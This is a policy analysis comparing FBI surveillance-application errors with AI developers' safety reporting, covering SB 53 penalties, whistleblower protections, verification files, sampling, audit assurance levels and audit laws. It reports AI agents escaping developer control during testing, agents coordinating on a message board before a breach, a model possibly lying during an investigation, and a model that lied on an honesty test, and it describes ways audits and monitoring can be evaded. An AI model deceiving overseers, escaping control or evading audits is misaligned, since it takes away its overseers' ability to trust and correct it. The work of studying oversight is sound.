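A surveillance judge hears only from the government, but once a model is released, outsiders can run their own tests and publish any results that differ from the developer's. System cards are public, so rivals, customers and former employees can look for mistakes in them, whereas few people outside the government see a surveillance application. The FBI also filed thousands of applications in five years, while a developer publishes far fewer safety documents and can take more care over each.

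These advantages mostly disappear for work inside the company. Outsiders can't test a research prototype, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face breach, or check whether anyone was watching it. The victim of an incident may be able to correct part of the developer's account, but Hugging Face couldn't see what had happened inside OpenAI in the weeks before the intrusion.

A state can demand internal records, as California has tried to do. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the breach, announced in August, and a subpoena served in late September. The state sued in November. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing,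 far more often than its public accounts of the summer suggest.

Many of those events may have been minor. The state says it can't judge because OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered the subpoenas mostly with published material and a few dozen redacted messages. The court has not yet tested these allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

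The two sides disagree about how OpenAI learned of the breach. In July the company credited its own security team, but according to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out only after Hugging Face informed it. Both versions could be partly true if Hugging Face's public announcement helped OpenAI's staff interpret what they found. A lawsuit may settle this, because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, but it could take years.

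### How rarely anyone paid for a false application

Lying under oath to a federal court is perjury, which carries up to five years in prison. That penalty applies only to deliberate lies, not to an agent who copies the wrong date by mistake. An oath gives people a good reason not to lie but much less reason to recheck what they already believe.

Prosecutors rarely sought even the penalties for deliberate falsehood. Kevin Clinesmith, the FBI lawyer who altered an e-mail during the Carter Page investigation, pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement. He received 12 months' probation and 400 hours of community service. No agent who swore to a Page application appears to have been charged, and no one appears to have been prosecuted over the 209 errors in the audited applications. The surveillance court mainly used a milder sanction, barring certain people from working on applications.

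James A. Baker, a former FBI general counsel who reviewed the first Page application, made a similar point about a bill that would require agents to certify that they had disclosed all doubtful facts. He says in R Street's *FISA policy changes that address issues unearthed in review of Carter Page* that the certification could matter if agents expect the FBI, the Justice Department and the court to enforce it.

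The FBI's record shows that errors in surveillance applications remain common when penalties are mostly theoretical and supervisors can sign without leaving evidence of a review. It doesn't show that oaths and files are useless, because nobody knows how many errors the applications would have contained without them. It also doesn't show how agents would have behaved if they had expected frequent, independent checks.

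### Where the checks on developers are weaker

Developers do not swear to their system cards, and no law requires them to keep a supporting document for every statement. Outside lawyers also reviewed a sample of the FBI's applications, and an Inspector General could ask for the files. ARI, a group that advocates for AI regulation, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement of California's law will depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) similarly find in *Catastrophic Liability* that verification is largely left to the companies or the evaluators they hire.

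Outsiders may not know which companies the law covers. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet the law's definition of a large frontier developer in January 2026. Others may have met it too, since the definition depends on how much computing power a company used in training, a figure companies don't have to publish.

Developers also have more money at stake than FBI agents do. An agent may badly want to catch a suspect, but a developer can lose customers to a competitor if an alarming test result delays a release. Kierans and colleagues argue that this competition encourages companies to put new capabilities ahead of thorough safety work.

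Many of the important statements in a developer's safety documents are forecasts or judgements, such as "the risk is very low". A file can show who made the judgement and what evidence they had, but no document can prove it correct. Later events may not help much either. Five years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence for a yearly risk of 1 per cent over one of 5 per cent, because the chance of five such years is about 95 per cent (0.99⁵) at the lower risk and still about 77 per cent at the higher. The FBI's applications also contained judgements, but the Woods file was for statements of fact, and the auditors checked those.

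Organisations can also use documents to avoid difficult judgements. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry formally complied while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An error count would miss this because every form could be complete and accurate.

Developers seem to face weaker formal checks than the FBI did, although more people can contradict them in public. This probably makes undetected errors more common in reports on in-house work than in reports on released models. But it doesn't justify concluding that developers' documents as a whole contain at least as many errors as the FBI's.

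### Why silence does not reveal bad news

Economic theory offers a reason to be more optimistic. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that a seller who can prove a product's quality will end up revealing it, even if the product is poor, because buyers will assume that a seller who says nothing has something to hide.

Suppose five developers test their models and get safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, where a higher score means a safer model. Each can only publish its real score with proof or say nothing. The overseer knows the possible scores and assumes that a silent developer's score is the average of those still unpublished.

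| Step | Unpublished scores | What the overseer assumes about a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | The developers with 80 and 100 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | The developer with 60 |
| 3 | 20, 40 | 30 | The developer with 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | Nobody |

By the end, the overseer knows every developer's score, even though the worst developer has published nothing. Several of the conditions this process requires don't hold for AI. If they did, overseers would have little need to force disclosure.

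The argument requires proof that the published scores are true. If the developer that scored 20 can claim 100 without penalty, the overseer learns nothing from a high score. Outsiders can check some scores after a model is released, but they usually have to take the developer's word for tests on internal versions.

The overseer must also know that the developer has the information. Suppose there are ten developers, and five have never run the test. Their models are as good as the others on average, so the overseer would expect a score of 60 from each. If the developers with 20 and 40 also stay silent, the expected average score for the seven silent developers is about 51 ((5 × 60 + 20 + 40) ÷ 7). The developer with 60 still gains by publishing, but those with 20 and 40 don't, because the overseer can't tell them from developers that never ran the test.

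Incident reporting is close to this case, since a developer that has announced no incidents may never have looked for any. Even a sceptical overseer can't assume the worst about a silent developer. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off on some platforms. Under the theory, readers should have concluded that every silent competitor had a similar fault, which would have been a poor inference because some competitors' filters may have been working properly.

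Developers can also have innocent reasons to withhold information, such as security or trade secrets, so a redacted passage could contain either a bad result or a good one that is dangerous to describe.

Finally, the overseer has to notice that something is missing. The surveillance judges could not infer anything from the FBI's silence about Page's contact with another agency because they had no reason to expect any contact. An AI regulator is in the same position if it doesn't know that a developer reran a test with better tools. Transparency indexes help a little by listing what a company has not disclosed, but they include only the items their designers thought of.

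Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful about voluntary openness. They argue that good documentation can reduce a careful developer's liability, and cite research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly look at how nuclear operators are governed. This could work for AI if insurers demanded similar evidence. But an insurer that relied on the developer's own documents would face the same problem as the regulator.

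### What a false statement could cost a developer

A company that cares only about money will lie if the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the probability of getting caught.

SB 53 bans frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Only large developers can be fined. According to the text of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, the fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

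An earlier version of the bill set the maximum fine at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The smallest company that counts as a large developer has revenue of about $1.4 million a day ($500 million ÷ 365), so the current maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue.

Suppose a false test result lets a developer release its model a week early and gain $5 million, and there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone finds out. The expected fine is at most $50,000, or a hundredth of the gain. The lie would be profitable even if detection were certain. With the original maximum fine of $10 million, lying would stop being profitable once the chance of detection reached 50 per cent.

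If exposure would also lose the company $200 million in business, however, the same lie would pay only when the chance of detection was below about 2.5 per cent (5 ÷ 201). The fine makes almost no difference to this result. A developer's reputation can therefore be a much stronger deterrent than SB 53, but only if customers care about the lie and someone is reasonably likely to discover it.

Other laws can raise the cost further. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, partly under its law against deceptive business practices. If a court counted 1,000 violations, the maximum penalty would be $10 million. SB 53's fine is also per violation, and a court might treat ten false statements in a system card as ten violations.

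People harmed by a model could also sue for negligence. Kierans and colleagues point out that US courts ask what precautions were reasonable, not just what was common in the industry. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio. Few tugboats carried one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a developer that ignored a well-known safety standard could owe far more than $1 million. But negligence claims generally require harm, so they do little about a false statement that causes none.

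No fine under SB 53's ban seems to have been made public. California's suit against OpenAI accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, but the suit's caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The ban may be hard to use because it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A developer also writes both the rule and the report on whether it followed the rule, so an unclear rule makes a false report harder to prove. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI cited unclear wording when a watchdog group accused it of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex.

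Larger fines for false statements could also encourage developers to say less. A company can reduce its risk of being fined by replacing a test score with a vague assurance that nobody can disprove. SB 53 limits this by requiring summaries of risk assessments, but those summaries can still be vague.

The calculation also explains only deliberate lies, and there is little evidence that most of the FBI's errors were deliberate. Unlike the perjury law, SB 53 allows a developer to be fined for an unreasonable mistake as well as for a lie, which should give companies a reason to check their documents. But a small team doing this work for a year could easily cost more than $1 million, so the fine alone would not justify much checking.

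### What whistleblowers can and cannot report

Employees can make detection much more likely because they may know that a statement is false without inspecting anything. California protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the authorities. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that SB 53 extends this protection to reports of misleading statements about catastrophic risk by making such statements illegal. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the law was violated.

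SB 53 also protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents when they warn of a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors each quarter, except with any director or officer accused in them. These rules should make it harder for senior managers to claim later that they weren't told, and the records could help investigators.

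The San Francisco Public Press is much more critical. It reports that amendments in early September 2025 removed contractors and board members from the bill's protections, and it describes the final law as protecting workers only after harm has occurred or if they predict a catastrophe. That description is too pessimistic about false statements, since an employee can report an illegal statement before it hurts anyone, but it is largely right about dangers that break no law. An engineer who feared an accident that could kill 20 people would not be protected, because 20 deaths is below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk.

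Excluding contractors leaves a serious gap because developers often hire them to look for weaknesses in models. If one of the contractors on Anthropic's platforms had noticed that the biological-weapons filters were off, that person would have had weaker legal protection than an employee. LawAI says that outside evaluators also have no protection against retaliation. According to the San Francisco Public Press, federal laws for aviation, cars and railways also protect contractors and cover any safety hazard.

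Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower version. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that if protection covered too many people, some would use it unfairly, and that companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets. This would be a good argument against protecting leaks to the press, but it is weaker against protecting reports to the Attorney General, which SB 53 exempts from the state's public records law.

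The penalty for retaliation is also small. LawAI puts the maximum government fine at $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for a false statement. An employee may have much more to lose. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the US Senate in 2024 that staff could lose all their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. Tech Policy Press expects such cases to be long and expensive, and criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. LawAI thinks a successful whistleblower could get damages. LawAI is probably right, because SB 53 provides for legal fees and court orders but leaves other legal remedies available. But an employee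 might have to go through a long case to find out.

Some employees speak publicly. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic loss of control. But whistleblowers can report only what they know or suspect. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known that its filters were off, so even perfect legal protection for whistleblowers would probably not have corrected the February risk report.

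### What carries over from the FBI's record

The kinds of error in the FBI's applications are likely to recur in developers' documents because people writing reports often reuse old text, describe their evidence as stronger than it is, and leave out facts that complicate the conclusion. Similar cases have already occurred at AI developers. Google relied on tests of an older model, and Anthropic reported that all 16 people in a survey had given a reassuring answer when one had not answered directly.

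The ways the FBI's checks failed are also likely to recur. Supervisors can approve a document without tracing its claims, and reviewers who already believe the conclusion can overlook contrary evidence. Important facts may never reach the people who need them, as happened at OpenAI with the agents' message board.

The 2.4 per cent error rate found in the first batch of applications doesn't predict how many errors a developer will make. That rate would mean 24 errors in a system card with 1,000 statements, but a careful developer might make five and a careless one 100. Many of the card's most important claims would also be judgements, which can't be counted this way.

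## Verification designs for AI developers and what each would catch

Overseers can check a developer's documents without first knowing how many errors to expect. The least demanding methods need little more than careful filing, while the most demanding put outside evaluators inside the company all year. Nobody seems to have measured how well any of these methods works at an AI developer, so the table below gives rough judgements, based mainly on how similar checks worked at the FBI. The table covers the four ways a report can fail: false statements, unsupported statements, omissions and events that nobody noticed.

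| Design | Catches best | Usually misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification file for every claim | False and unsupported statements | Omissions, unnoticed events | A few months of staff time per system card |
| Named person attesting | Deliberate falsehoods and omissions | Honest mistakes, unnoticed events | Almost nothing |
| Internal reviewer outside the team | False and unsupported statements, some omissions | Unnoticed events, mistakes the whole company shares | Staff time and some delay |
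| Unannounced random sampling | Widespread false or unsupported statements | Rare errors, omissions, unnoticed events | A week or two of work |
| Completeness review of raw records | Omissions | Events that left no record | A great deal of reading, and access to secrets |
| Adversarial review | Important omissions, weak reasoning | Small errors, unnoticed events | Scarce experts |
| Independent incident investigation | False statements and omissions about a known incident | Other incidents that nobody noticed | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more |
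| Resident evaluators | Omissions, some unnoticed events | Systems hidden from them | Probably several million dollars a year |

### One claim in a verification file

Suppose a developer plans to publish this sentence in a system card: "The released model solved 12 of the 40 tasks in our cyberattack test, below the 20 at which we add safeguards." The sentence contains four facts, and the author has to file a record for each. A colleague then checks each fact against its record.

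| Fact | Record in the file | What the colleague finds |
|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the released model | The model's digital fingerprint in the test log, and the fingerprint of the model on the release servers | They differ, because the tested version is six weeks older |
| The test had 40 tasks | The task list saved with the test | Correct, but three tasks crashed and counted as failures |
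| The model solved 12 | The transcript and score for each task | Correct |
| Safeguards start at 20 | The safety framework in force on the release date | Correct |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. Here it reveals a mistake that a reader of the system card could not have noticed.

The developer repairs the three broken tasks and tests the released version, which solves 17 of the 40. Some of the increase could be luck, since a model's results vary between runs. The conclusion still holds, but the margin has fallen from eight tasks to three, and the author corrects the sentence before publication.

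The author then locks the file and sends its fingerprint to the regulator on release day. FBI field offices could rebuild a missing Woods file before a review, and the court would hear only that they had accounted for the file. If a developer rebuilt its file, the new file's fingerprint wouldn't match the one the regulator held.

If another employee had run the same test with better tools and the model had solved 24 tasks, the file would not show it, because the author chose what went into it. A developer can partly fix this by having its testing software record every run automatically and adding the full list to the file. If the list shows seven runs and the system card reports one, the author has to explain the other six. Someone could still run a test outside the usual software, but that would take more effort than leaving out a result.

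If each statement takes half an hour to check, a system card with 1,000 statements would take about 500 hours, or three months for one person. Software could do some of the checking because most of the records are already digital. For a company with over $500 million in revenue, the delay to a release probably matters more than the wages.

The other danger is that staff spend their time producing a tidy file instead of thinking about risk, as one FBI field office complained. A developer can reduce the paperwork by requiring full records only for statements that bear on safety. For example, the state laws also require developers to list the languages a model supports, but checking that list doesn't require a locked file.

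### Who signs and who checks

A named manager could attest that the system card is accurate and that they know of no important fact missing from it. Congress now requires something similar for surveillance applications. An attestation mainly discourages deliberate falsehoods, and it can't reveal a fault the manager doesn't know about.

The head of the testing team knows the results best but may badly want the release to go ahead, while a chief executive usually knows too little about the details. A developer could therefore ask the head of testing to attest to the results and the chief executive to attest to having asked every relevant team for contrary evidence. At OpenAI, some staff knew about the agents' message board when the leaders in charge of incident response did not. A written question to each team might have alerted those leaders, but only if the staff had realised that the board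 mattered.

An internal reviewer from outside the testing team can check the file while mistakes are still easy to correct. The FBI's reviews often left only a signature. To avoid this, the developer's software could require the reviewer to open each record and note what it showed. The reviewer would still work for the company, but could report to someone who doesn't set the release date.

The developer can also measure the reviewer's catch rate by planting mistakes in the draft. If a colleague plants 20 and the reviewer finds 12, the catch rate is 60 per cent. If the reviewer also finds 9 real errors, the draft probably contained about 15 (9 ÷ 0.6), and about 6 remain. The true number could be higher, because real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, and someone must remove the eight planted mistakes the reviewer missed. But even a rough result would show how many errors authors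 make before review, which nobody knows for the FBI.

### How many statements to check

An outside checker rarely has time to check every statement. If a share p of the statements is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, the checker needs enough statements to bring that figure down to 5 per cent:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

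| Share of statements that are wrong | Statements to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 28 |
| 2.4% (all errors in the first batch of FBI applications) | About 123 |
| 1% | About 298 |
| 1 in 2,651 (material errors in that batch, as first reported) | About 7,900 |

Checking 123 statements at half an hour each takes about a week and a half, and checking 7,900 takes about two years. The 7,900 figure assumes the checker samples from a very large pool of documents. In a single document with 2,651 statements and one material error, the checker would have to examine 95 per cent of the statements, about 2,518, to have the same chance of finding the error.

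A small random sample can show whether a developer is careless. If a checker finds no errors in a sample of 123 statements, the true error rate is probably below 2.4 per cent. But the document could still easily contain one mistake that would change a regulator's decision.

Targeted checks are much better than random sampling at finding an error in a statement that the safety conclusion depends on. Suppose a system card makes 1,000 statements, its safety conclusion depends on 40 of them, and one of those 40 is wrong. A random sample of 123 statements would include the wrong one only about 12 per cent of the time. Checking all 40 would always include it, with about a third as many checks. The checker should choose the 40, because a developer could steer attention towards its strongest evidence.

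However, targeted checks can't produce an error rate, and they miss mistakes in places nobody thought important. It makes sense to do some of each. In both cases, the checker should choose which statements to check only after the developer has locked its file, so that the developer can't prepare for the check the way FBI field offices did.

### Searching the raw records

A completeness reviewer starts with the company's records and looks for important facts missing from its report. The records could include test runs, security alerts, staff messages and the models' transcripts. The reviewer's findings depend heavily on who selects these records.

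In the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of this selection. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To test whether this larger collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.

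A reviewer could check a system card the same way, by drawing 100 blocks of computing time at random from the company's records and asking which test or training run each belonged to. If a tenth of the time had gone to runs missing from the company's list, about ten of the blocks would have no match. Brundage and colleagues recommend accounting for computing power to detect models that a company hasn't shown its auditors, but warn that this is technically difficult.

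A search of records can't find events that were never recorded, and a search of security alerts would not have revealed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors. The volume of material is also a serious problem. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so METR relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was assessing. Some of those agents were copies of the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

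Developers also have good reason to worry about letting outsiders read everything, because a leaked transcript could help an attacker and a leaked training method could help a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. They also point to mergers, where a "clean team" can read confidential files but stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

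The Illinois audit law takes a similar approach. A version of the bill from before final passage lets developers require auditors to work on site and restrict their note-taking. Working on site seems reasonable, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it very hard to trace hundreds of statements to their sources.

### Arguing against the developer's conclusion

Adversarial review is meant to catch wrong conclusions in documents that are otherwise accurate and complete. The reviewer gets the same records as the authors and must write the strongest case against their conclusions. An adversarial reviewer of Anthropic's survey of 16 employees would have had good reason to ask why the company followed up only with the five who gave worrying answers.

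Adversarial review is good at finding one-sided evidence and important omissions, but poor at finding wrong dates. A reviewer whose job is to object may exaggerate, so the person who decides on the release should also read the authors' reply.

Reviewers need to know roughly as much as the authors, and few people do. Those people also change jobs. Of the writers and advisers behind the guide to SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. Someone who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to annoy it now, though these moves don't show that anyone's work was biased. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. These would make reviewers more independent but worsen the shortage.

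### Investigators and resident evaluators

Independent investigators can correct a false account of an incident and may find a cause the company missed. Their work starts from a known incident, so they are unlikely to discover unrelated ones that nobody has noticed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log cases of misbehaviour systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing the work.

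Such an investigation can be expensive even when nobody charges a fee. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI during its six days at the company. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI was the subject of the inquiry, its funder and the supplier of its main tool. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complained that "unproven and currently flawed tools" were making up for "completely inadequate human time".

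METR also acknowledged that its investigators knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though the investigators stand by their conclusions. Auditors can therefore feel pressure to be lenient even when the company doesn't pay them.

An investigator with a legal right to enter wouldn't need the developer's invitation. The EU has moved some way towards this. In June 2026 it set up a panel of 60 independent experts, who can issue an alert about a concrete risk from a general-purpose model. An alert activates the European Commission's investigative powers. A third of the panel's members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

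Resident evaluators would work inside the company all year. They could test the safeguards on every platform, read alerts as they arrive and attend the meetings where staff decide how to respond. This design has the best chance of catching an event that employees missed. On 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a cybersecurity test could continue, a resident evaluator might have asked why the agents were sending one another messages. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting evaluators inside the labs as part of a wider plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

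Resident evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years may come to think like them. At Boeing, employees whom the company paid but who worked on the regulator's behalf knew about an alarming simulator test and didn't report it. Having someone other than the developer pay evaluators, and rotating them regularly, should reduce this risk, although each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems. Resident evaluators also rely on employees to tell them which systems exist, so they could miss one that the company wanted to hide.

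### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine many of these checks in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Auditors take a lot on trust at AAL-1 and almost nothing at AAL-4.

| Level | Length | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test one system from outside, read some internal documents, largely accept the company's word | Any intentional concealment, and practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
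| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Repeat some internal tests, sample logs, interview staff, confirm that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
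| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Add tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In the cyberattack test example, an AAL-1 auditor would probably take the developer's word for which version it tested. An AAL-2 auditor would be much more likely to find the mismatch, and might also find the run in which the model solved 24 tasks, since an AAL-2 audit should detect companies that select favourable results.

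An auditor can also be right about the system they examined but give a misleading picture of the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. In early 2026, an auditor could have tested the biological-weapons filters on Anthropic's public product and found them working, without learning that they were off for contractors. A developer can also change a filter or add a tool a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and automatically withdraw a conclusion when one of its key assumptions stops being true.

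They also have a rule that if a company denies access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other fields do. An auditor who knows that a log exists and asks for it can infer much more from a refusal than the public can from a developer's silence.

Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain, and the estimates may be too low. The credits for METR's six days at OpenAI would have used most or all of the budget for an AAL-1 audit. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have some interest in making audits look worthwhile. But even if an AAL-2 audit cost $5 million, that would be 1 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

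### Checking whether developers kept their own rules

A narrower kind of audit asks only whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, discuss six decisions that a company has to make about such a review:

- who conducts it
- what information the reviewer can use
- how the reviewer assesses compliance
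- what the company discloses afterwards
- how the findings affect development and release
- when the review takes place

For each decision, the paper suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. It argues that reviews are likely to improve compliance and give outsiders more confidence, but also to create security risks, add costs and possibly damage a company's reputation. It suggests that borrowing practices from other industries can reduce these problems.

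A review's timing can determine whether it makes any difference. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether its framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. A reviewer who examined this before the release could have asked OpenAI to add the safeguards or clarify the rule, but a year later could only have recorded a breach or an ambiguity. Disclosure also matters, because if companies can keep bad findings private, the published reviews will make compliance look better than it is.

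A compliance review checks only whether a developer met the limits in its framework, however lax they are. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49 per cent of the time on an honesty test, and the company's limit was 50 per cent. A reviewer could correctly confirm that the model was within the limit without having to consider whether it was wise to release a model that lied that often.

### Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor

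Illinois is so far the only US state to require audits of frontier developers. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

| Law or bill | Status | Who must have an auditor | Who chooses and pays | Who approves auditors |
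|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | The developer | Nobody in advance, but auditors need "demonstrated competence" |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Nobody, under SB 813 | A developer that wants an assessment | A state agency |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Nobody | No rule | No rule |
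| Federal FRONTIER Act | In House committees in September 2026 | Large developers need a yearly audit, and "very large" ones also need a licensed verifier | The developer | The Department of Commerce would license the verifiers |

The version of the Illinois bill that allows limits on note-taking also forbids payment that depends on the audit's result and bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent an obvious bribe, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year, as factories in Gujarat could under the old rules.

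The developer also controls much of what the state will read. It must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send it to the authorities within 30 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, would give an oversight body the full report for AAL-3 and let it inspect the audit itself.

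A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, so the first fine might cost no more than a good audit. Bad publicity would probably deter developers more than the fine.

Levi and colleagues note that Illinois can charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of running the act. Legislators could extend this fee to pay auditors assigned by the state, which could make the system more independent. A strong objection is that there may be too few qualified auditors, and the Italian reform worked better where the assigned auditors had more expertise. A state could respond by assigning only the lead auditor, who would hire specialists in biology or computer security.

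California is trying to develop a supply of AI auditors without requiring anyone to use them. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency will also set procedures for suspending or removing them, for instance because of conflicts of interest or misrepresentations in their reports. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from a model, the court can take an audit into account, which gives developers some reason to get one. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

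These audits still lack agreed standards. The software industry group BSA called a state framework for verifiers premature and welcomed late amendments to SB 813 that removed a requirement that the state develop minimum safety standards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, though Bogen considers the California laws a small step in the right direction. California could therefore approve auditors before anyone has agreed on what a safe model is. That is a good reason to be cautious about certificates of safety, but auditors can check whether a test score matches its log, or whether the developer tested the right version, without such a standard.

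The FRONTIER Act would go further than any of the state laws. Large developers would need a yearly independent audit, as in Illinois. Each "very large" developer (probably about five companies) would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess it continuously. The Commerce Department would set minimum technical qualifications and independence rules for verifiers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the approach. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill sets up this post in a single line, although its holder would have to write the rules on conflicts of interest, funding and the content of assessments. Much of the verifiers' independence would therefore depend on regulations that have not yet been written.

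The bill has sponsors from both parties, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would also override state rules on third-party audits, so if a similar bill became law before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

In October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that would override some state laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, and evaluators would not need a licence under it. Without a licence to lose, a lenient evaluator would risk little except a bad reputation, and its leniency might attract some developers.

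Amodei's proposals of the following month are more demanding. Besides evaluators inside the labs, they include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. They are an outline for legislation and have no legal force. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. This objection is weaker against audits that only large developers must undergo, but stronger against licensing auditors, because developers could lobby over who gets a licence.
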